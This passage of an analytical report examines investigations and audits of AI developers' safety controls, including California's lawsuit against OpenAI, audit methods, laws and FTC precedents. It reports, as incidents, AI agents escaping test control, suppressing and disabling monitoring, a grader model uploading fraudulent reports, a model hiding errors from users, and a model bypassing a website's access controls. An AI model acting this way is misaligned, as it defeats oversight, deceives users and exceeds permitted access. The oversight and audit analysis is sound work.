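A request for figures can produce evidence that did not exist before. An official could ask, for example, how many alerts about agents probing internal systems OpenAI received in the first half of 2026, and how many led staff to stop a run. Even if no document contained either number, the company could work them out from its logs. If there were 400 alerts and staff stopped six runs, the decision of 27 June would look like normal practice. If staff had stopped nearly all the other runs that triggered alerts, it would look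 like a lapse by the people on duty that day. Hundreds of pages about that one alert could not show which explanation was right.

Figures depend heavily on how the company counts. It might merge repeated alerts into one or leave out alerts that a program closed automatically. The official should therefore ask for the definition and method along with the number. This turned out to matter in California.

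### From California's subpoena to its lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the intrusion in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 30 September. He said his office was asking "additional questions", so OpenAI had probably already answered some. On 16 November, 47 days later, the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that unsafe testing is a public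 nuisance, which in California law is a harm affecting a community or a considerable number of people.

On misuse controls, California's complaint mainly alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately removes them when it trains and tests. This is hardly in dispute, since OpenAI had disclosed that the classifiers were off in July. The state still has to show that testing without them was unreasonable or that OpenAI misled people about what replaced them. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which would be difficult to prove without the policies and the records of how staff applied them.

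California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. According to the complaint, the company also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

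OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Pusateri also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the company's published technical report, a separate independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

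Both accounts of the reply could be accurate. Officials can learn a lot from a briefing, but it is usually not given under oath and may leave them with no documents to check it against. If California's description is right, everything OpenAI produced was either already public or had gone to people outside the company. None of it would show what staff said to one another about an alert or who approved a test.

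OpenAI could fairly argue that 47 days is a short time for a large document production, which companies usually deliver in stages. That argument is weaker for the list of incidents, because OpenAI gave the state a number, so someone at the company must have counted something. Without the text of the subpoena and the lawyers' letters, though, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI refused a clear request or was still negotiating over a vague one.

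Accounts also differ on when OpenAI knew about the attack. California says in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it, but OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July and what staff found the next day. The alert log and the messages from those two days should resolve this. Alabama's fourth request, for everything about OpenAI's discovery of the intrusion, would have covered these records.

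California sued over OpenAI's conduct, as Florida had done, instead of asking a judge to enforce the subpoena. The lawsuit gave it the right to demand evidence under the court's rules. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that court cases can reveal a lot about secretive companies, but that a settlement before trial could prevent this.

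The state already had enough material for a detailed complaint, much of it from OpenAI's own publications. The complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company that publishes a lot may make itself easier to sue, even if it provides little in response to a subpoena.

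California wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI develops and tests its models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), it also wants OpenAI to restore money or property gained through unfair competition, give up the profits of its alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement, which could make the total much higher. Even so, an order to improve monitoring would probably change more than a fine would. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

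### Eighty losses of control and nineteen reports

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models. That figure and the figure of 80 count different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that the company was hiding at least 61 cases.

The 19 are reports on a public page that OpenAI set up after the Hugging Face attack. In September OpenAI announced a framework for deciding which incidents to include. According to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), the framework covers unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, at every stage from development to public use, whether or not they harm anyone. The earliest of the 19 dates from January. The latest dates from 6 October, when a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of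 its findings.

Several of these cases do not resemble a break-in. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself hidden reminders to conceal errors from users. In another case, an unreleased model added instructions to its notes to disregard its own constraints. OpenAI found 27 such notes and published them as a single case.

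OpenAI reported the 80 cases to the attorney general's office, and all of them occurred in testing. Nobody has published the wording of its admission, and the state has described the cases inconsistently. The complaint describes them as times when OpenAI "lost control of its autonomous AI agents". A statement by Bonta's office, reported by The Vanguard USA, calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". A model that writes a file to the open internet without permission has arguably escaped control, but few people would call that a cyber incident. IBTimes UK noted that the cases are not 80 separately confirmed attacks.

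It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The state describes the Hugging Face attack as a single incident, although about 700 agents took part. A company that counted each escaped agent, test run or affected outside system would get very different totals. Some of the 19 published cases are probably among the 80, but those that happened outside testing should not be.

Forlini reported that the four cases OpenAI disclosed in the week of 16 October had all happened in June, and that OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September. A figure given in November could therefore be higher than one from October simply because the company had searched more of its logs. In one of the four cases, which OpenAI classed as critical, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI did not name the website, but the case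 sounds like the break-in at an Australian health statistics portal that California cites in answer to OpenAI's claim about severity.

Even so, the gap is large enough to justify the state's demand for details. According to NPR, California says 80 cases is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. A table listing each case's date, model, affected systems and discovery date would resolve most of the uncertainty, and OpenAI could prepare one without revealing how its models work.

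Neither figure is a rate. According to *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026), OpenAI has warned that its published reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. Eighty cases would be alarming in a thousand test runs but much less so in ten million. Both figures also concern agents acting without anyone's instruction, so they are almost no help in judging how well OpenAI stops a customer who sets out to do harm.

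### Three requests about one control

An official who wanted to know about misuse would have to ask about it directly. Take the control at issue in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's review of accounts that its systems flag for planned violence. Three short requests, one each for a policy, figures and case files, could reveal more about it than a demand for every document on user safety. The first might read:

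> Produce documents sufficient to show each version of the criteria your staff used, between 1 June 2025 and 30 September 2026, to decide whether to refer a user to the police. State when each version took effect and who approved it.

This would bring in perhaps a dozen pages. The official would learn when OpenAI relaxed its criteria for calling the police, which the company did not tell Global News when asked. Because of the words "sufficient to show", OpenAI would not have to search for every email that mentions the criteria, but its reply would probably not explain why it changed them. An official who wanted the reasons would also need to ask for the approval memo.

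> For each month in that period, state how many accounts your systems flagged for planned violence, how many of those a person reviewed, how many reviewers recommended for referral to the police, and how many you referred. Explain how you counted. If you cannot give a figure, explain why.

The answer would be a table with four numbers for each of 16 months. Together with the dated criteria, it would help explain why referrals rose so sharply in 2026. If the number of flagged accounts stayed level while the share referred jumped in the month the criteria changed, the new criteria are the likely cause. A gap between recommendations and referrals would show how often someone overruled the reviewers. If OpenAI could not say how many flagged accounts a person had read, that would itself be an important finding.

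> Produce the complete case file for every account that a reviewer recommended for referral and you did not refer, and for 100 accounts that we will choose at random from a numbered list of those that reviewers dismissed. Remove users' names and contact details.

This is the most burdensome of the three, because someone would have to remove personal details from every file. The files would include the alerts, the conversations that staff read, their notes and the final decisions. The officials would pick the dismissed accounts, so the company could not choose its best work. By reading the files, they could find reviewers who misapplied the criteria, but not dangerous users whom the systems never flagged.

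The official could also use the files on overruled recommendations to test one of the central allegations about Tumbler Ridge. The victims' families allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended in June 2025 that the company tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar. If they did, the files should include that recommendation. If it were missing, the official could ask the reviewers under oath whether they had made it.

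## How companies audit themselves, and how such audits have fared

A company's own auditors can ask for the same case files and figures as a government official, without a subpoena or a negotiation over search terms. They also know where the logs are and which engineer understands them. But they work for the company whose controls they are judging, and the company decides who reads their findings. Older industries have dealt with this mainly by changing whom the auditors answer to.

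### A team that reports to the board

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal audit, in the corporate governance sense, as a team that evaluates a company's risk management and controls, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors. The team is part of the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. At an AI developer, the engineers who run the classifiers would be the first line, and a risk or compliance team that advises and challenges them would be the second. The internal auditors, who do none of the work they evaluate, would be the third.

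Boards need an internal audit team because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how reliable that assessment is, for example by reporting that the method behind it is flawed.

Schuett found no public sign that the leading developers had an internal audit team. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking whole companies' compliance with their safety frameworks, as opposed to testing models or certifying security. Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. The last problem may be the hardest for AI developers,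 since many of the people who understand misuse classifiers are the ones building them.

AI researchers have also designed audit methods. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues describe one with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors establish what a system is for and whom it could hurt, then find out who built it and which documents exist. They gather those documents, test the system, and weigh the results against the company's principles. Raji and colleagues applied the method to two imaginary products, a tool for screening child abuse cases and a photo booth that detects smiles. They found that even the photo booth could cause harm, because it could fail people with autism, who may express emotion differently.

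That method mostly concerns a system's design before launch. A misuse control has to work every day afterwards, so auditing one also requires the methods financial auditors use on a company's accounts.

### Auditing one control, from criterion to board report

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is. The Next Web headlined its article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If both refer to the same lapse, as seems likely, an average of about 400,000 chats a day went unscreened. The steps below apply ordinary audit practice to a control like this one and do not describe any audit that Anthropic carried out.

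The auditors begin by choosing a criterion, the standard against which they will judge the control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, promises "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", with access controls for trusted users who are exempt. Nobody can test that promise as written, so the auditors have to turn it into statements that are true or false on a given day. These might be that every chat passes through the classifier unless the account is on a list of exemptions, and that each exemption has a named approver and an expiry date.

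This choice largely decides the result. Auditors who asked only whether the classifier blocked enough harmful test prompts could have passed it in all eleven months, because a classifier can accurately judge the messages it receives even if others never reach it.

Next the auditors collect evidence, preferably from sources that don't depend on each other. The classifier's own log lists only the chats it processed, so to find any that bypassed it, the auditors need a complete list from elsewhere, such as billing records or the computers that run the model. They also need the exemption list, the history of configuration changes and interviews with the engineers. It helps to follow one chat from the user's screen to the log for each route into the model, including the tools that contractors and staff use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "portfolio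 blindness" for the mistake of examining a company's most visible system and missing a riskier one elsewhere.

The auditors then mostly compare the complete list of chats with the classifier's log. Any chat missing from the log should belong to an exempt account. A computer can check every entry, and where that is impractical the auditors take a sample. They can also send prompts that should trigger the filter through each route and see which get an answer. If the company still has the unscreened chats, the auditors can run the classifier over them and count how many it would have stopped. A count near zero would make the gap much less alarming, but the control would still have failed.

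The auditors record the criterion for each finding, what they found instead, the cause and the likely effect, and then grade the finding. US financial auditors call a minor fault a deficiency and one that deserves the board's attention a significant deficiency. The most serious grade, a material weakness, means there is a reasonable possibility that a serious error would not be caught in time. The grade depends on what could have happened as well as what did. Contractors are known people working under an agreement, so they are less likely to attack than anonymous customers are. But the missing filter and the failure to notice it for eleven months are separate findings, and I would grade the second more severely, because whatever hid this gap could be hiding others.

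Each finding then gets an owner and a deadline. The engineers design the remedy, because auditors who designed it would later be checking their own work. Switching the filter on for contractors would fix this gap. If the gap arose because new tools start without filters, the company also has to change that default. Some months later the auditors repeat the matching test and close the finding only if the control has worked throughout the interval.

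Finally, the head of internal audit reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, and attaches management's reply as a separate document. The committee should also see which earlier remedies are overdue. An investigator who obtained the file would read the drafts too. If a finding dropped from the most severe rating to the least severe after a meeting with executives, the investigator would want to know what the executives said.

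A yearly audit is probably too slow for this industry. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits. They discuss quick ad hoc reviews and continuous auditing as alternatives. The matching test suits continuous auditing because a program could run it every night.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI do

Anthropic's published procedure differs from this in one important respect. Every three to six months the company issues a Risk Report covering its safeguards as well as its models. In-house experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the directors, receive the report and the internal criticism only after that approval.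 They have to approve the report themselves only when the company's case relies heavily on how little its models add to the risk from other developers' models.

At Anthropic, the executives who decide on a release also decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. The company partly makes up for this by sharing the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom might object. Its policy also provides for regular internal reviews and, about once a year, a third-party review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The third-party review does not cover substantive outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that every Risk Report came out on time and reached the right people without looking for chats that had gone unscreened.

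In October 2024 Anthropic published the results of a self-check, listing four ways it had fallen short of its policy. These included a round of model tests that was three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and revised the policy to deal with two of the other shortfalls. These changes may well have been sensible, but they show how a company that writes its own policy can resolve a shortfall by changing the policy.

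The Next Web raised a similar concern in 2026 about Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report acknowledged that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help but concluded that the models do not meet the new threshold. An internal auditor could address this by reporting the result under both thresholds.

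Anthropic has gone further than most companies in letting outsiders review its internal findings. METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team reviewed its 2025 pilot risk report with access to the passages redacted from the public version, according to Anthropic (2025). In 2026 METR reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage.

A later review by METR shows what an outsider can add. It examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR criticised the small sample and framing of a staff survey used to support the argument, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, and agreed only because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests. The review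 did not cover misuse, but a reviewer could find similar weaknesses in a company's case for its misuse filters.

Nobody had reviewed the August report in this way when The Next Web wrote about it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an external review in April, but had not used it for that report. Anthropic had also redacted one incident, although its own model, Claude, had read the account and concluded that the incident was important and that the company could publish it in some form. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming things it could have kept quiet, but only on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst, which readers of the public version cannot check.

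OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group oversees the company's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. A second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, serves as its public summary for the EU. OpenAI published this document on 28 May 2026 and said it also explained how the company's practices fit California law. OpenAI formally assesses the *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once a year, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

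A dispute in February showed how much findings of compliance depend on who interprets the criterion. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary because the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It based this on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and has said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI may be right about the model, but without such a measure an auditor cannot verify that the company followed its framework.

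The voluntary commitments that developers signed at the White House in September also covered independent auditing. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI soon afterwards fired three safety employees, accusing them of sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of the three had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood Research for the Hugging Face review. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. Whether or not the firings were justified, an outside review that depends on employees is fragile if they are unsure what they may share.

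### How much an outside audit could find

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They count METR's early work on Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at the lowest level. As of January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

| Level | Typical access | What it could find | What it would miss | Rough cost |
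|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks with one system and some internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with log samples, decision records and staff interviews | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
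| 3, high | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An audit at the lowest level would probably have missed the eleven-month gap, since Anthropic's documents presumably described the filters correctly. A second-level audit might have found it, if the auditors had thought to sample the contractors' chats. Access alone is not enough, since Anthropic's staff had much better access than auditors at either level and still took eleven months to find the gap.

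### What the law requires

California and New York rely on developers of the most advanced models to check themselves and disclose some of the results. Neither state requires these developers to hire an outside auditor.

| Law | Required self-check | Required disclosure | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Assess catastrophic risks; review the framework yearly | Framework and release reports to the public; summaries on internal use to the state | No |
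| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Framework to the public; incidents to the state within 72 hours | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Assess the framework yearly; assign responsibility for assurance | Reports on each model to the AI Office | Not of the company, though usually of the model |
| California, SB 1119 (companion chatbots) | Assess risks to children yearly | Notices to parents when a child disables safety settings | Yes, on child safety |

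The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, so a developer can break the law by ignoring its own document. The framework must cover internal governance and be reviewed yearly, according to ZwillGen. It must also address catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Those risks could include misuse by staff. Before a release, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. It also sends a confidential summary of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services (DLA Piper, 2025).

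SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which leaves out much ordinary misuse. Filters against biological weapons clearly fall within the definition. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, which is below the threshold, so nothing in the law obliges OpenAI to assess its rules for calling the police.

According to a California Assembly analysis, a draft of the state's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety rules from 2030. The delay was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement. In September 2026 the state decided to regulate the auditors instead. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the two new laws, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according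 to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But the laws do not require companies to hire an auditor.

From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with California law must register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and their reports must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards. They must keep those reports and the supporting documents for at least ten years, so a future investigator could seek records from the auditor as well as the company. An executive order of 18 September also directed a state agency to recommend by mid-November whether independent verifiers should work on site at leading developers.

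SB 1119 is the clearest exception in California because it requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Illinois may also become an exception, as Tech Jacks Solutions reported that its House unanimously passed an audit mandate for advanced AI in May 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its eighth commitment is to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company's handling of systemic risk is adequate. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company can choose how to provide that assurance, so an internal audit team would satisfy the commitment. The Code also expects independent outsiders to evaluate the most capable models, a much narrower task than auditing the companies that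 run them. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

### How a self-audit becomes evidence

An internal audit finding can show that a company's public claim is deceptive. For example, auditors might tell a developer's managers in March that contractors' chats bypass the filters, and in April the developer might assure business customers on its website that the filters screen every chat. An official with both documents would need little other evidence, because the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive.

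SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's filters probably already had the gap when the company published its first Risk Report in February 2026. Since nobody had noticed it, Anthropic could plausibly claim the excuse for any errors about the filters in that report. Its claim would have been much weaker if it had repeated the errors after its staff found the gap. The important evidence is therefore when staff found the gap, whom they told, when the company made the public statement, and who approved it.

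Anthropic avoided this problem by publishing the failure and, according to rud.is, revising an earlier risk rating for the worse. Disclosure prevents a contradiction but gives critics an admission they can use. California, for example, quoted OpenAI's own reports in a lawsuit. That risk is one reason some companies run sensitive audits through their lawyers.

A company can also use an audit in its defence. Under one of California's new laws, an audit by a state-approved verifier is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. Lawyers writing on Mondaq find the phrase unclear, but say it suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If an audit found a serious fault and the company left it unfixed for months, the audit would be just as relevant to the plaintiff's case.

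### Facebook, Twitter and the assessments that missed the problem

Privacy law has the longest record of compulsory checks on technology companies' controls. The FTC usually settles cases through consent orders, which commit companies to continuing duties. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties for violating an order. Many orders also require regular assessments by an outside professional.

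Facebook accepted such an order after the FTC accused it of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. The order became final in 2012 and was to last 20 years. Every two years an independent assessor had to certify that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor.

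PwC's second assessment, covering the two years to February 2015, found Facebook's controls effective. During that time an app built by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected data on as many as 87 million people, most of whom had never used it, and the data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015. PwC's next assessment, covering the period to February 2017, again found the controls effective. Most of the public heard about the affair only in March 2018.

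The assessments were less thorough than the word "audit" suggests. The lawyer Megan Gray pointed out in 2018 that an assessor under these orders could rely heavily on management's assertions about its controls. Facebook described its privacy programme, and PwC tested the company against that description. In 2014 Facebook's rules allowed apps to collect data about a user's friends, so Kogan's collection would not have looked like a failure of its controls. The FTC later alleged that Facebook did not screen apps before giving them access to data, and that how strictly it enforced its rules depended partly on how much money a developer brought in. An assessor would have needed to examine enforcement decisions to see that. An auditor who tests a classifier only on the messages that reach it makes a mistake similar to PwC's.

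Twitter's first order, in 2011, followed two intrusions in which hackers took administrative control of the service. It required a security programme and an outside assessment every two years for ten years. From 2013 to 2019 Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, but also used that information to target advertising. This affected more than 140 million users, and in 2022 Twitter paid a $150 million penalty for breaking the order. The assessors can be partly excused for missing the misuse, because their job was to examine security and the advertising team was breaking a promise about privacy. An assessment confined to one team's controls can easily miss what another team does with the same data.

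Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, and accepted a much stricter order. The new assessor must gather facts and test samples independently, may not rely primarily on management's assertions, and reports every quarter to a new privacy committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and designated compliance officers must regularly certify compliance and face personal civil and criminal penalties for false certification. Facebook must also review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch, and report within 30 days any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that Facebook could still decide how much data to collect. If so, even a rigorous assessor would be testing the company largely against its own standard.

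The stricter assessment found more problems. In May 2023 the FTC announced that the independent assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and it proposed tightening the order again. Meta, formerly Facebook, disputed the allegations and challenged the agency's power to change the order.

Twitter's audit under its second order went less well. The accounting firm it had hired as assessor, Ernst & Young, withdrew in early 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed much of its staff. The company, by then called X, accused the FTC of pressing the firm to reach a negative conclusion and asked a court to end or relax the order. A magistrate judge refused in November 2023. Both orders may already cover parts of the chatbots that Meta and X now offer, but only where the chatbots handle users' personal information, so neither order would require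 an assessor to check whether a chatbot helps someone plan an attack.

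## What records and tests can prove about a control

A company's documents, sworn answers and audit reports can support four claims about a control: that it existed, that its design was sensible, that it ran, and that it worked. Proving one of these does not prove the next. PwC's assessments of Facebook, for example, established that the company had privacy controls, but not that those controls protected users' data. Documents can often show whether a control existed but almost never whether it worked, which is usually what the public wants to know.

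### Four claims about one classifier

Suppose an official wants to know whether a company had a classifier screening chats for planned violence in June 2025. To show that it did, the company could produce a dated policy, the code, and the configuration file that switched the classifier on. The configuration file is the best evidence of the three, because a policy may describe a classifier that engineers had not finished building. Proving that a control did not exist is much harder, since a search that finds no records may just have been done badly. A sworn answer that the company had no such control would be better evidence than a missing document.

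Whether a control's design was sensible depends on what the designers knew and which alternatives they rejected. Pre-launch test results, the history of the threshold and the messages in which staff argued about it help show this. Documents can also reveal much about the design itself. An engineer could have spotted the flaw in OpenAI's test sandboxes from an accurate description, before an agent exploited it. The official also has to allow for hindsight, because a threshold that looks lax after a shooting may have looked reasonable to staff who were already dismissing thousands of false alarms.

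Only logs or other traces of its operation can show that the classifier ran. Anthropic's written policy, for example, would not have revealed the eleven-month gap in its filters. Human review leaves traces too. If a reviewer closed forty long conversations in ten minutes, they cannot have read them, even if the case notes are complete.

Showing that a classifier worked requires knowing about the harmful chats it missed, and no company has a list of those. Companies tend to report how many requests they blocked, which shows only that the classifier ran. That number can rise because the classifier improved or because more people tried to misuse the model. A lack of known victims is also weak evidence, because most people who describe an attack never carry it out, and a victim may never learn that the attacker used a chatbot.

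### Counting what the classifier missed

The last claim is hard to prove from real chats. Suppose customers have 10 million chats in a month, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
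| Total | about 10,095 | about 9,989,905 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged chats are harmful, even though the classifier is fairly accurate. A reviewer who dismisses 99 flags out of 100 may therefore be doing the job well, but an official who saw only the dismissal rate could easily conclude otherwise. Checking the flags is manageable, since one person spending a minute on each could read them all in just over four working weeks.

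The five misses are harder to find, because they lie among nearly 10 million other chats, or one in every two million. If an auditor reads a random sample of 1,000 unflagged chats, the chance of finding even one miss is about 1 in 2,000. Finding none is almost no reassurance, because a much worse classifier would probably give the same result. If the classifier had missed 500 harmful chats, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 95% of the time.

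If the auditor reads a share *f* of the unflagged chats, the chance of overlooking any particular miss is 1 − *f*, and the chance of overlooking all five is (1 − *f*)⁵. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, (1 − *f*)⁵ must equal 0.05, which makes *f* about 0.45. The auditor would have to read about 4.5 million chats. At a minute each, that is roughly 37 years of full-time work, nearly all of it spent reading strangers' harmless conversations.

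Auditors can find more misses by reading the 10,000 unflagged chats that scored closest to the classifier's threshold, where misses are most likely. This takes no longer than reading the flags. It should find the borderline cases, but it will not find requests disguised so well that the classifier scored them as harmless, and those may be the most dangerous.

Another approach is to start from harms that came to light by other means, such as an arrest or a lawsuit, and check whether the system had flagged the person responsible. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar to check an automated monitor that looks for cheating by AI models during tests. Its staff found examples of cheating by hand, then ran the monitor on them to estimate how many it missed. If such a monitor caught 40 of 50 known examples, a count of 200 cases would suggest a true total of about 250. But people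 tend to find the conspicuous cases first, so the real total could be higher, and AISI therefore treats its own counts as lower bounds.

### Planted tests

In a planted test, the auditor writes a harmful request and sends it through the system. The auditor already knows that each test should trigger the control, so they do not need to search millions of chats for a miss.

If the auditor runs 300 independent trials and the control stops every one, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. A control with a 1 percent failure rate would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of stopping all 300. In general, *n* trials without a failure put the 95 percent upper limit at about 3 divided by *n*, so showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such trials. The classifier in the example above, which misses 5 percent of harmful chats, would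 be expected to fail about 15 of the 300 trials and would have about a one in five million chance of passing them all.

This result holds only for the kind of attack the auditor tried. Three hundred English requests for help with a shooting are weak evidence of how the control handles the same requests in another language, or a plan spread over several chats. People who want to misuse a model will look for kinds of requests that haven't been tested. The trials must also be independent, and 300 rewordings of one request are closer to a single trial.

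Even a 1 percent failure rate would give someone who made 100 separate attempts a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Developers rely on account monitoring to notice repeated attempts, so auditors should test whole accounts as well as single messages. They could invent a user who describes preparations for an attack over two weeks, then check whether the system flags the account and whether a reviewer reads it and recommends calling the police. This would test the staff as well as the software, provided that very few people at the company knew about it. Such trials are slow, though, and 30 without a failure would only put the failure rate below about 10 percent.

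Planted tests examine the control as it is on the day of the test. They cannot show what it would have done in June 2025 unless the company has kept the old model and filter settings. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and expire when those conditions change. They also propose that auditors compare the statistical behaviour of the tested model with that of the public model to confirm that the two are the same.

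### What each level of access adds

An official can send planted tests to a public chatbot without the company's help, as the Government Accountability Office's testers did. Most other tests depend on what the company lets outsiders see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to explain fully why this matters. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to a system and read what comes back. With white-box access, the auditor can examine everything inside the model, including its weights, and train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding material, such as code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

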